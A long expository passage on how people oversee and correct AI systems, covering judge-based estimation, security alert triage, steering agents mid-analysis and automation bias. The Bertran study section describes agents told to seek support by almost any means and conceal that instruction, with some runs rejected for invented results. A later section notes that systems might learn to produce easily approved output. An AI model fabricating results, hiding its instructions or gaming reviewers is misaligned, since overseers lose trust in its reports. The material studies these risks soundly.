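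Dorner and colleagues also proved that when the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, it can at best double the value of the human labels. The regulator's judge is more accurate than the system it grades, with 86% agreement against a pass rate of 80%, but it still saves little. Dorner and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, so the savings they measured are out of date, but their proof doesn't depend on the model. Newer judges can also be weak. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched human preferences in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. If there were no ties and each side won half the time, that would mean a correlation of about 0.37 and a saving of about 13%. Such comparisons are partly a matter of taste, so a judge that checks for a listed fall should do better.

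The analyst may care less about the pass rate than about whether a new instruction beats the old one. Gao and colleagues apply the same correction to the difference between two systems. How much it helps then depends on how closely the judge's score differences follow the human ones, which can be harder to achieve than agreement on the scores themselves. If the judge overlooks falls, it will give the old and new rows the same grade, and it won't reduce the grading she has to do to measure that change. On six machine translation datasets, they found that grading both systems on the same inputs was generally more efficient than grading them on different ones. For the regulator, that means grading the old and new rows for the same 200 complaints.

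### How security analysts retrain their alarms

Computer security has the longest record of this kind of feedback. A security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks, may receive tens of thousands of alerts a day. *CORTEX* (2025) cites studies in which nearly 99% of alerts were false alarms, and industry reports of 40–45%. Real attacks are so rare among ordinary events that random sampling would waste almost all of the analysts' time.

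Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues, in *AI 2*, described an influential early system in 2016. It used three months of logs from a company's online platform, 3.6 billion lines in all, and summarised each user's day in 24 numbers, such as successful logins. The system, AI2, then repeated a daily cycle:

1. Three outlier detectors score how unusual each user's behaviour is, and AI2 averages their scores.
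2. A second model, trained on analysts' past verdicts, scores how much each user's behaviour resembles an attack.
3. AI2 shows the analyst a fixed number of users, half from the top of each list.
4. The analyst marks each one as normal or as a type of attack, and AI2 retrains both models for the next day.

Half of the outputs come from the outlier list, which gives the analyst a chance to see new kinds of attack. The other half are chosen using her earlier feedback.

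With 100 checks a day for 12 weeks, outlier detection alone caught 42 of 318 known attacks. AI2 caught 143 when it started with no labels, and 211 when it started with 28 days of old labels. With 200 checks a day, the two did equally well in the first week, but in the twelfth week AI2 caught 86.8% of the attacks and outlier detection caught 7.9%.

The paper also reports a fivefold cut in false alarms, but this compares AI2 at 200 checks a day with outlier detection at 1,000. At 200 checks each, their false positive rates were almost the same, because nearly everyone flagged by either method was innocent. The paper describes the 12 weeks as a deployment in some passages and a simulation in others. The detection rates count only reported attacks, so they leave out any that nobody noticed. Veeramachaneni and colleagues acknowledge that the system treats such attacks as legitimate activity.

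Other researchers used verdicts to reorder a single list. Das and colleagues published Active Anomaly Discovery in 2016. *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (2017) extended the method to a common detector made of many random decision trees and tested it on eight standard datasets. *Active Anomaly Detection for time-domain discoveries* (2019) applies it to astronomy and explains the procedure. The software shows an expert the item with the highest score. If she confirms that it is an anomaly, the software leaves the model unchanged and shows her the next item. If she rejects it, the software changes the weights of the trees so that the anomalies she has confirmed score higher than the items she has rejected.

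Siddiqui and colleagues' 2018 method also asks about the top-ranked item but, according to *Wisdom of the Contexts* (2021), adjusts the ranking after every answer. These methods can require many answers. *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery* (2019) treats 3,000 answers as a reasonable budget for a large dataset.

All of these methods show people the highest-scoring cases rather than the borderline ones. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for this choice in a system at Google. Analysts have to investigate the most likely attacks anyway, and attacks are so rare that a model still learns from each one it gets right.

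Google's system searches up to 250 billion events a day. One of its detectors looks for reverse shells, which are commands that connect a computer to an attacker and give the attacker control. Loose rules cut the events to about 70,000 a day, a small model cuts those to about five, and after removing duplicates the system sends analysts roughly one ticket every two days. A language model wrote the 20,000 examples that first trained the detector, but the detector only looks for patterns of words and symbols. It retrains every day on the analysts' verdicts, and the weight of each verdict falls steadily to zero over 180 days.

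Momeni and colleagues compared this detector with a copy that never learned from verdicts, using a year of commands from Google's logs:

| | Real attacks flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Copy without feedback | 43 | 107 |
| Detector retrained daily | 53 | 30 |

The retrained detector found all 43 attacks that the copy found and ten more. If tickets came in at the live rate, it did so with surprisingly little feedback, only about 86 verdicts in 180 days. But the comparison covers only commands that at least one version flagged, so it can't show how many attacks both missed.

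### Feeding triage decisions to language models

In newer systems, a language model triages alerts, deciding which to close and which to pass to a person. *CORTEX* records analysts' whole investigations, including their searches and findings, so that developers can train and test AI agents on the steps as well as the verdict. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) describes an AI investigator that can add attacks that analysts confirm to its list of high-risk patterns, and false alarms to its record of normal behaviour.

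*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) goes further and uses analysts' decisions to rewrite the triage instructions themselves. Its data are alerts that a large company's security analysts had dismissed or escalated. For each of four types of alert, a language model first drafts instructions from 100 past decisions. REFINE then runs them on batches of those alerts and has a model revise the instructions based on the errors. It samples cases by how serious the error is, taking missed threats first, then false alarms, then correct decisions.

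REFINE accepts only instructions that catch every threat among the 100 alerts, and from those it picks the version that makes the most correct decisions overall. If no version passes, people keep triaging all the alerts. Chen and colleagues chose a fixed requirement over a combined score because a small change in wording can make the number of missed threats jump, so it is hard to set a sensible penalty for them.

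They then tested the instructions on 150 later alerts of each type. REFINE caught every threat for three of the four types. For the fourth, it caught 80.7%, despite perfect results on the first 100 alerts, while rival methods, including GEPA, caught between 49% and 58%.

After deployment, people check a sample of the alerts that the AI closed. A single missed threat or a significant drop in accuracy triggers a new round of rewriting. Each round uses recent decisions rather than a growing archive, because an alert that once signalled danger may be harmless after the company blocks that route of attack. The complaints pipeline needs the same kind of check on its unflagged cases.

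### How many readings are enough?

To estimate a pass rate, the number of outputs the analyst needs to read depends on the margin of error she can accept. If the true rate is near 80%, she needs to read about 250 randomly chosen outputs, without a judge, for a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many, or about 980.

If she finds no errors, the formula for the standard error gives zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. The rule of three is better here. It says that after n random checks with no errors, the highest error rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is about 3 ÷ n. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest compatible rate. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p is about 3 ÷ n.

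| Random checks with no errors | Upper bound on the error rate | Possible errors in 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 150 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

One error in 200 checks raises the bound from 1.5% to about 2.4%. She should choose the number of checks in advance, because the bound no longer holds if she keeps reading until she gets 200 consecutive clean rows. If she changes the instruction after finding an error, she needs a new sample.

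The bound also applies only to the group she sampled. If 2% of complaints mention a fall, a random sample of 200 will include about four of them. Even if the pipeline gets all four right, it could still be missing about half of all falls (53% by the exact formula, since the 3 ÷ n shortcut is too crude for so few cases). REFINE's tests have the same limit. Its four sets of later alerts contained 66, 60, 19 and 5 threats, and even a perfect score on the set of five is compatible with missing up to 45% of such threats. To bound the miss rate for falls at 5%, the analyst needs about 60 complaints that mention a fall, all handled correctly, and she must find them without relying on the pipeline's own flags.

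When an analyst's labels are used to train a model, she can stop labeling once more labels no longer improve results on a separate random sample. The gains can shrink quickly. Momeni and colleagues trained a detector on artificial examples, and it scored 0.83 with 100 examples, 0.93 with 1,000 and 0.95 with 20,000, on a scale where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms.

For a weekly table, the analyst could read 100 complaints chosen at random and another 100 chosen by cost or disagreement. If the pass rate is 80%, an estimate from one week's random sample has a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the pipeline doesn't change for four weeks, combining the 400 random readings reduces the standard error to 2 points. In the first week, before she knows what kinds of error to look for, she would do better to choose all 200 at random.

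## How can an analyst steer an AI agent during a long analysis?

The complaints pipeline runs the same steps every week, so the regulator's analyst can check a sample, change an instruction and run it again. Suppose the safety committee now asks a more open question, whether patients on blood pressure medicines fall more often than patients on other medicines. The analyst gives an AI agent the complaints and the national prescription figures. The agent writes a plan, divides the work into branches by medicine, age and month, draws interim conclusions, and uses them to decide what to examine next. After an hour it returns a report.

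Steering means redirecting an AI system while its work is in progress. Suppose an agent spends an hour analyzing complaints about patient care, and in the first few minutes it drops every complaint that gives no age. If relatives who write on behalf of frail patients often leave the age out, the agent loses many reports of falls, and every later comparison has the same gap. An analyst who reads only the final report may learn of the exclusion when most of the hour's work already needs redoing, and the report can't show her what the agent would have found without it. Steering would let her restore those complaints when only a few steps depended on them.

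### How far conclusions can spread

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, measured how much such choices matter. They gave each AI agent one of three datasets, a hypothesis to test and the exact quantity to estimate. The hypotheses were that football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, that AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, and that watching television news is linked to how closely people's policy positions match their ideology. The agents chose how to clean the data, which other variables to account for and which statistical method to use.

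The experiment used four models and five personas, which are instructions that set the agent's attitude. One persona was neutral, one told the agent to expect the hypothesis to be false, and one told it to expect the hypothesis to be true. The fourth told the agent to search for the strongest defensible evidence for the hypothesis. The fifth told it to maximise the supporting evidence by almost any means and to keep this instruction out of its report.

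An AI auditor read the whole transcript of each of the 4,946 runs and rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results or the wrong quantity. The remaining 3,303 runs still gave conflicting results. On the television question, some showed a positive effect and others a negative one, depending on choices such as how many variables the agent accounted for and whether it pooled different election years.

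The agent concluded that the hypothesis was supported more often with the most extreme persona than with the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on television news and 66 on programming. An expectation that the hypothesis was true or false shifted the results only modestly. The auditor rejected 57% of runs with the extreme persona and 21% of those with the sceptical one. These rejections narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

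An analyst's steering can have the same effect as a persona. If she redirects the agent whenever a result disappoints her and lets it continue whenever a result pleases her, she is searching for support for the conclusion she wants. She should therefore record her reason for each intervention, and that reason should hold whatever the result. For example, restoring the complaints without an age is justified either way. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompts along with the code and data, and reporting the spread of results over many analyses.

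The experiment shows why the agents' choices need attention, but nobody steered the agents during these runs, so it doesn't show whether a person would improve those choices. In a further test, the researchers gave agents the documented method of a human team that had studied the red cards, and the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. For that method at least, settling the main choices beforehand kept disagreement between the agents small.

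### Five points of intervention

The analyst can intervene at several points, and each later one usually leaves less of the work to save.

| Point | What she might do in the falls analysis | What she can still save |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying the question | Explain that "more often" means per prescription | Nearly everything |
| Editing the plan | Add a comparison between patients of the same age | All the work that follows the plan |
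| Correcting a step | Restore the complaints that give no age | Steps that didn't use the faulty result |
| Redirecting a branch | Drop the monthly comparison and look into dizziness | The rest of that branch |
| Stopping | End the run because the prescription figures are for the wrong year | Further time and cost |

### When should the agent ask?

The analyst's earliest chance to intervene is when the agent asks her a question. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) list three drawbacks of asking: it interrupts the person, delays the work until she answers, and reduces her trust if it happens too often. They suggest that an agent should ask when the expected value of the answer outweighs these drawbacks.

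Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent will misunderstand "more often", and that a misunderstanding would waste 40 minutes. Asking first saves 12 minutes on average, so it is worth interrupting the analyst for three minutes. A question about a detail the agent has only a 2% chance of getting wrong would save less than a minute. Asking is more worthwhile if the analyst might not notice the misunderstanding, because the committee could then issue a warning based on it.

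Pu and colleagues sort missing information into four kinds: the goal, the constraints (such as a threshold), the inputs (such as which file to use) and the context (such as what a team's jargon means). They removed one or two pieces of information from tasks that agents could normally complete, then let the agents question a simulated user. On one set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded every time with full instructions, given three attempts. With two pieces missing, it succeeded on 39% of tasks when it couldn't ask questions and 81% when it could. They deliberately included many tasks that agents failed when details were missing, so the drop in everyday use is probably smaller. They also found that a vague phrase such as "the file" could do more harm than leaving the detail out, because the agent often guessed wrong with confidence.

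The timing of the answer matters too. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, model it with an upper limit:

value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − commitment)

Commitment is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. If three quarters of the actions so far depend on it, an answer that would have saved 12 minutes at the start can now save at most 3 minutes.

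They then tested the effect of timing in more than 6,000 runs on 84 incomplete tasks. The software supplied the missing information at a fixed point in the run, without waiting for the agent to ask. The figures below come from the set of tasks where timing mattered most, and give the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the information arrived | Goal missing | Input missing |
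|---|---|---|
| In the original instruction | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first tenth of the run, while information about inputs stays useful until about halfway. But the figures show less of a contrast, since both kinds brought only about a quarter as much benefit 30% of the way through as they did at 10%. The groups were also small, so it is safest to assume that both kinds of question belong near the start. Late information can still help in some cases, such as code repair tasks, where telling the agent about a missing constraint 90% of the way through raised success from 0.56 to 0.68.

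On their own, the models asked questions late or not at all. In 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, the first question came about halfway through on average. All three models now have successors, which may behave differently.

The simulated users in both studies already knew the right answer, but a real analyst may not, because people often work out their criteria by looking at outputs. If the agent asks the regulator's analyst what counts as a fall without showing her examples, she might forget about near-falls. She would probably give a better answer if the agent showed her five borderline complaints in the first few minutes and asked which ones to count.

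### Editing plans and correcting steps

Two experiments from 2024 tested displays for the next two points of intervention. The models they used are long out of date, but the participants' behaviour is still instructive.

For *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues first watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT. About a third of the participants' 301 prompts were attempts to steer it, and 36 prompts corrected an assumption it had made. The researchers then built two tools that showed such assumptions and let people edit them. Phasewise presented the whole task in three stages: assumptions, plan and code. Stepwise presented one small step at a time, each with its own assumptions and code.

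Eighteen people completed two tasks with each of the two new tools and two with an ordinary chat version. Every task contained two traps. For example, when asked for the best-rated Nivea products, the AI could answer incorrectly if it overlooked Nivea's sub-brands or misread the ratings column. Participants felt more in control with the new tools than with the chat version and found it easier to intervene. But the tools made no detectable difference to how often participants succeeded or how long they took.

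In 31 of the 108 attempts, participants said they had finished when an error remained, although they knew their job was to find the AI's mistakes. This happened 13 times with chat, 10 times with Phasewise and 8 times with Stepwise, and the differences could be due to chance. A larger study might have found a benefit from Phasewise or Stepwise, but this one shows that feeling in control is poor evidence of a correct result.

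Frequent chances to steer also had drawbacks. Steering took effort and delayed the result, and participants sometimes had to commit to a choice before they could see its consequences. If someone edited the code and then changed an earlier assumption, the tool regenerated everything below and discarded the edit. Several people wanted to see a result first and correct it afterwards. Kazemitabaar and colleagues therefore suggest that the AI attempt the whole task before offering detailed control.

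That advice suits a two-minute analysis, but in an hour-long run the first result may come after the best time to clarify the goal. The regulator's analyst could first ask for a rough answer from 200 complaints, then use it to correct the plan before starting the full run.

*WaitGPT* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for checking and changing individual steps of an analysis. Of eight people interviewed for the paper who used ChatGPT for data analysis, seven hardly looked at the code while the AI was writing it, so small errors could spread through the rest of the analysis. The tool turns the code into a diagram as it appears, with a box for each operation, such as filtering a table or calculating an average. The user can open a box to see how many rows went in and came out, change a setting, and rerun the analysis without asking the AI to write it again.

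An analyst could have noticed the dropped complaints in a diagram like this, because the row count would have fallen sharply at one box. Twelve people who tried WaitGPT said it made errors easier to spot and gave them more confidence in the results. Bai, Huang and Li use the same idea in BobFlow, a later system in which the person and the agent work with a diagram of the data's path instead of a script.

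### Redirecting a branch with AdaLens

A diagram of operations is less helpful when an agent follows several lines of inquiry at once. For *AdaLens*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) worked for six months with three researchers who use AI agents for data analysis. One of them tracked the agent's plans in a separate document, but the document's links to the results went out of date. Another had to keep asking follow-up questions to pursue a direction that came up during a run.

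The paper draws two requirements from this work. Observability means the analyst can follow which directions the agent has explored, what it has found and what evidence supports each finding. Steerability means she can redirect the agent while it works.

In AdaLens, an orchestrator agent decides what to investigate and passes plans to several worker agents, which write and run the code in parallel. Each worker returns a summary and individual findings, with the supporting charts, code and output. The orchestrator reads these before it plans the next round.

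The main display borrows from diagrams that trace the characters in a story, with the dataset's columns as the characters. Time runs from left to right. Each plan appears as a card, which becomes a summary card when the work is complete, and small symbols on the card stand for the findings. Each column is a line that runs into the findings that use it, and its label grows with the number of findings that involve it in that round. In the falls analysis, an analyst who saw a large "month" label and a tiny "age" label would know that the agent was putting more effort into month than age.

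She can click on the display to change what the agent does next:

- Focus tells the orchestrator to give more attention to a summary, a finding or some columns.
- Ignore tells it to avoid them unless the main question later requires them.
- Elaborate asks for a deeper explanation of one summary or finding, without branching into unrelated work.

AdaLens turns each click into a written request. When the analyst clicks Focus or Ignore on a summary or finding, she can edit the wording before the request is sent. The request takes effect in the next round, so work already under way continues. To change that work, she uses the controls on the plan cards, which let her create, launch, pause, modify or terminate a single line of inquiry without ending the run. A terminated worker finishes its current operation before it stops.

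In one case study, a social media analyst wanted to understand "hot_degree", an unexplained measure in a set of Twitter posts. AdaLens proposed two plans. He paused both, then terminated the one examining categorical and yes/no variables and let the one examining numeric variables continue. That plan linked the measure most strongly to an account's number of posts, media items and followers. He then created a plan to predict the measure from those three, and the resulting formula accounted for about 95% of its variation. The controls let him direct the analysis as he wanted, but a close fit doesn't prove that the measure's creators calculated it that way. Because he ended the other plan, it also remained unclear whether the categorical and yes/no variables mattered.

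In the second, a sports analyst explored tracking data from one basketball game. He told AdaLens to ignore two columns about the ball's position, then to focus on a summary about blocked shots between two players, Andrew Bogut and LeBron James. When it reported more of these blocks in the first period than in the third, he chose Elaborate to find out why. This option is convenient, but it can produce an explanation for a pattern that arose by chance. There are few blocked shots between two players in one game, and the analyst did not ask whether the difference was larger than chance would produce.

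Twelve students then used AdaLens for 15 minutes of set tasks on school performance data, followed by 10 minutes of free exploration. Nine completed the set tasks with only the written instructions. During the free exploration, 11 went back to earlier findings and checked the data or evidence behind them, and nine used Focus or Elaborate. Two participants pointed out that an analyst still has to keep up with the agent to steer it well.

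The students gave AdaLens an average of 87.08 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire of ten statements about whether a system is easy to use and learn. Scores above 84.1 earn the top grade, A+. The score doesn't measure whether the students' analyses were correct, since someone can find it easy to steer an agent towards a false conclusion. All 12 participants thought AdaLens would suit long analyses better than chat, but the study had no comparison system, so they were relying on their memories of chat.

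Liu and colleagues describe their evaluation as initial and call for longer, comparative studies. A useful study would plant errors in datasets with known answers, as in the 2024 experiment. It would then give one group AdaLens and another a chat window, and count the wrong conclusions each group accepts.

### How people supervise coding agents

Records from coding agents can show how people's habits change over time, which laboratory studies can't because they last only an hour or two. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, Claude Code shows an approval prompt, where the user allows or refuses a proposed action before the agent carries it out. Users can also switch to automatic approval or interrupt the agent while it works.

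People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work between one user message and its next stop. Anthropic interprets this as people no longer checking each action and instead stepping in when something needs redirecting. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors people missed, and attention can lapse when an agent usually does well.

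Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. The table gives the most common reasons for each kind of stop, from samples of 500,000.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
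| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about a third of the interruptions supplied context or corrections, so an interruption doesn't reliably mean that someone has caught a mistake. Claude itself classified the reasons for the interruptions. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

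Most of this work was also much shorter than the falls analysis. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and by early January 2026 only one in a thousand exceeded roughly 45 minutes. Programmers can also often test whether their code works, while the regulator's analyst has no quick test for whether a conclusion about falls is true. Anthropic acknowledges that people may be slower to adopt this style of supervision in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

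### Who decides what?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript and listed the important decisions. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished) and 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and what code to write).

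The agent took about ten actions after each user message. It took about eight when the user kept control of execution and 16 when the agent did most of the planning. An analyst who hands over the planning therefore gets fewer natural opportunities to correct the agent.

Users who knew more about the task succeeded more often. The study rated each user's expertise in the task at hand, so an accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she told the agent exactly which accounting rules to enforce. Sessions rated as novice ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate users and above. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the rates were 4% for novices and 15% for experts.

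This is good news for analysts who know their field but can't write code, but the link between expertise and success may be weaker than it looks, because a model judged both from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went well could make its user look more expert. Passing tests are also weaker evidence of success in data analysis, because code can run without errors and still answer the wrong question.

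Planning is also harder to separate from execution in data analysis. How to treat missing ages, or whether to pool several years of data, can look like a detail of execution, but choices like these helped separate the positive results from the negative ones in Bertran and colleagues' experiment. In the formative study for IntentLint, Feng and colleagues found that undocumented assumptions entered AI-generated code unnoticed.

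The regulator's analyst can't review every line of code, but she can have the agent include a few of these choices in its plan. Before the full run, she could ask it to list every rule for excluding complaints, how it will count patients who take several medicines, and what it will compare the falls with. She could also tell it to pause if any step removes more than 5% of the complaints. The agent would then have paused in the first few minutes, when it dropped the patients whose ages were missing.

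## How reliable are analysts' judgements?

Corrections, samples and steering all depend on the analyst's verdict, which isn't always reliable. She may disagree with an equally competent colleague, or with her own verdict from last month. Seeing the AI's answer first may also have swayed her, and after a year of reviewing she may check less carefully than she used to. These problems need different remedies. For example, a second reader can catch a slip, but not if both readers are following the same AI.

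### When competent people disagree

Suppose a patient writes, "I went dizzy on the stairs and grabbed the rail." One analyst at the regulator records a near-fall, because a medicine that makes people dizzy will eventually make someone fall. Her colleague leaves it out, because he thinks the table should count only events that happened. Both understood the complaint but disagree about what the committee needs, so rereading the complaint won't resolve their disagreement.

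Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied labelling work with this kind of ambiguity in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. The data included conversations about health and vaccination in New York, which community workers had sorted into 20 themes. When 15 paid online workers independently labelled the same 19 excerpts, their agreement beyond chance was low to medium, depending on the theme. Some of the disagreement was probably due to carelessness, but specialists can disagree too, as the experts who graded notebooks for Databricks did, even with a shared rubric.

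### When one person changes her answer

In Zhang and colleagues' study of research ideas, repeated ratings by the same person had a reliability of only 0.59. Inconsistency like this limits how well anyone else can match an analyst's grades. Suppose the regulator's analyst has a settled view of every row but marks the opposite by mistake 10% of the time. If she grades the same rows twice, her two sets of grades will match on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An AI judge that always gave her settled view would match either set on only 90%. A judge that agrees with her grades on 86% of rows may therefore match her settled view on more than 86%.

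An analyst can measure her own consistency by regrading 50 old rows without looking at her first grades. If the changes go in both directions and she can't explain them, they are probably slips. If most of the changes go in the same direction and she can give a reason, her criteria have probably changed, and she should update the written instruction.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. In Schroeder and colleagues' main experiment, groups of five people labeled each of 200 New York excerpts, and a label counted if at least three of the five chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4. The unaided groups chose 40% of GPT-4's labels on average, compared with 81% to 87% for the groups that saw the suggestions. The groups with suggestions also felt more confident, though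 they worked no faster.

The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. Unaided groups found four excerpts in which people said they based vaccine decisions on data, whereas groups with text suggestions found 19. The same GPT-4 output scored 0.47 out of 1 for accuracy when judged against the unaided labels and 0.79 when judged against the assisted ones. The experiment can't show which labels were better, since the suggestions may have reminded people of themes they had overlooked. But if the regulator's analyst looked at the pipeline's rows before grading her random sample of 200, they could influence her grades in the same way, and her estimate of the pass rate could come out too high.

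In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) report an older experiment with known right answers. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others used "cognitive forcing" designs, which were meant to make them think first. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to replace.

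| | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

The AI improved average performance, but when it was wrong, people who saw its answer immediately did far worse than people with no help.

In the experiment most similar to the complaints pipeline, *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted errors in the figures. The workers caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that, like the missing falls, can be recognised only by someone who understands the rules for what counts as a valid figure.

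Reviewers with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. It made no meaningful difference whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, so first impressions mattered less than Beck and colleagues had expected. Every reviewer saw the AI's answer, so the experiment did not measure how many of the missed errors they would have caught without it.

### Evidence from military identification tasks

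Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested automation bias with a task that a junior military analyst might do. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify an aircraft as their own side's or an adversary's from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They changed it 23% of the time.

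People who knew a little about AI changed their answers after getting AI advice more often than people who knew nothing about it, but the rate fell again among those who knew more. According to the study's formula, the most knowledgeable participants switched about as often as those with no background in AI. The rate includes switches to both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show that a little knowledge makes people's judgements worse.

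*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared how 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey did the task. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%, but these percentages include trials in which the advice was right. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8% and 18%. Wrong advice overturned right answers more often than that, because these rates also include people whose first answer was already wrong and who had no reason to switch.

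The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in 44% to 45% of trials. That figure appears to include people whose first answer was already correct and who kept it. The totals of 516 and 1,592 trials are close to what we would expect if they included every easier round with AI advice, whether or not the advice contradicted the participant. The figure is therefore poor evidence that people distrust good advice.

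Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' lower error rate, but they say they can't prove it. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap in error rates remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the two surveys were three years apart. Cadets are also not working intelligence analysts, who may have weeks rather than seconds to reach a judgement.

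### How data analysts check an AI's work

A long analysis gives people more to check than a single answer. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 professionals at a large software company check analyses by ChatGPT's data analysis tool. The professionals could read the tool's explanation and code and open the original, intermediate and final tables. They completed 52 checks, and 39 of the analyses contained errors.

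In 41 of the 52 checks, people began with the procedure, asking what the AI had done. They read the explanation for the general approach, then looked at particular steps in the code. This is a good way to find an operation in the wrong order, and two participants spotted such an error from the explanation alone. People often turned to the data after something in the procedure worried them, and checked whether the values made sense, for instance by filtering the original table or seeing whether percentages added up to 100.

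Checking the data can reveal problems that the AI's account leaves out. One participant who started with the tables found faulty values in a column relevant to the question. Outside knowledge also helped, as when someone noticed *Jurassic World* in a list meant to contain only Bollywood films.

Some participants approved wrong answers because they relied on the AI's procedure to judge its result. One task was to find how many items bought in November were later returned, and the AI counted units instead of distinct products. One participant looked through the original data but used the AI's explanation and code to work out what answer to expect, then accepted the result because it matched. In another task, the AI counted each booking as a separate flight. One participant doubted the result at first, then felt reassured after comparing the explanation and code with the data. Another thought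 2,800 flights in a day was a lot and investigated.

The regulator's analyst could avoid this circular check by writing down what she expects before she reads the agent's report. If she knows that about 2% of complaints mention a fall, she would expect about 200 falls in 10,000 complaints, so a table built on 40 should make her suspicious even if the code looks sensible. Gu and colleagues also noticed that people often found errors faster when the AI had stated its assumptions about the data. Their study describes how people check and doesn't estimate how many errors analysts miss in ordinary work. The participants knew that the AI might be wrong, which probably made them more careful than usual.

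### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

These experiments lasted an hour or less. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse over months and years, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to handle the rare failures. But she relied on the routine work to keep her skills fresh and to know what was going on, so without it she is less prepared to handle those failures.

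They argue that AI agents make this worse. An agent produces plans, actions and results faster than its user can read them, and it repeatedly asks for permission to continue. The user gets tired of the requests and starts taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. She also does less of the work herself, so she gets worse at judging it. If developers train the system on her hasty approvals, it may learn to produce output that is easy to approve.

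Controlled experiments have found automation bias and anchoring, and Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of lost skill and reduced vigilance among people who use automated systems. They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is a different task from catching an agent's mistakes. The claim that a year of overseeing agents makes someone worse at it is an inference from this evidence, and Mitchell and colleagues call for research on such decline in real workplaces.

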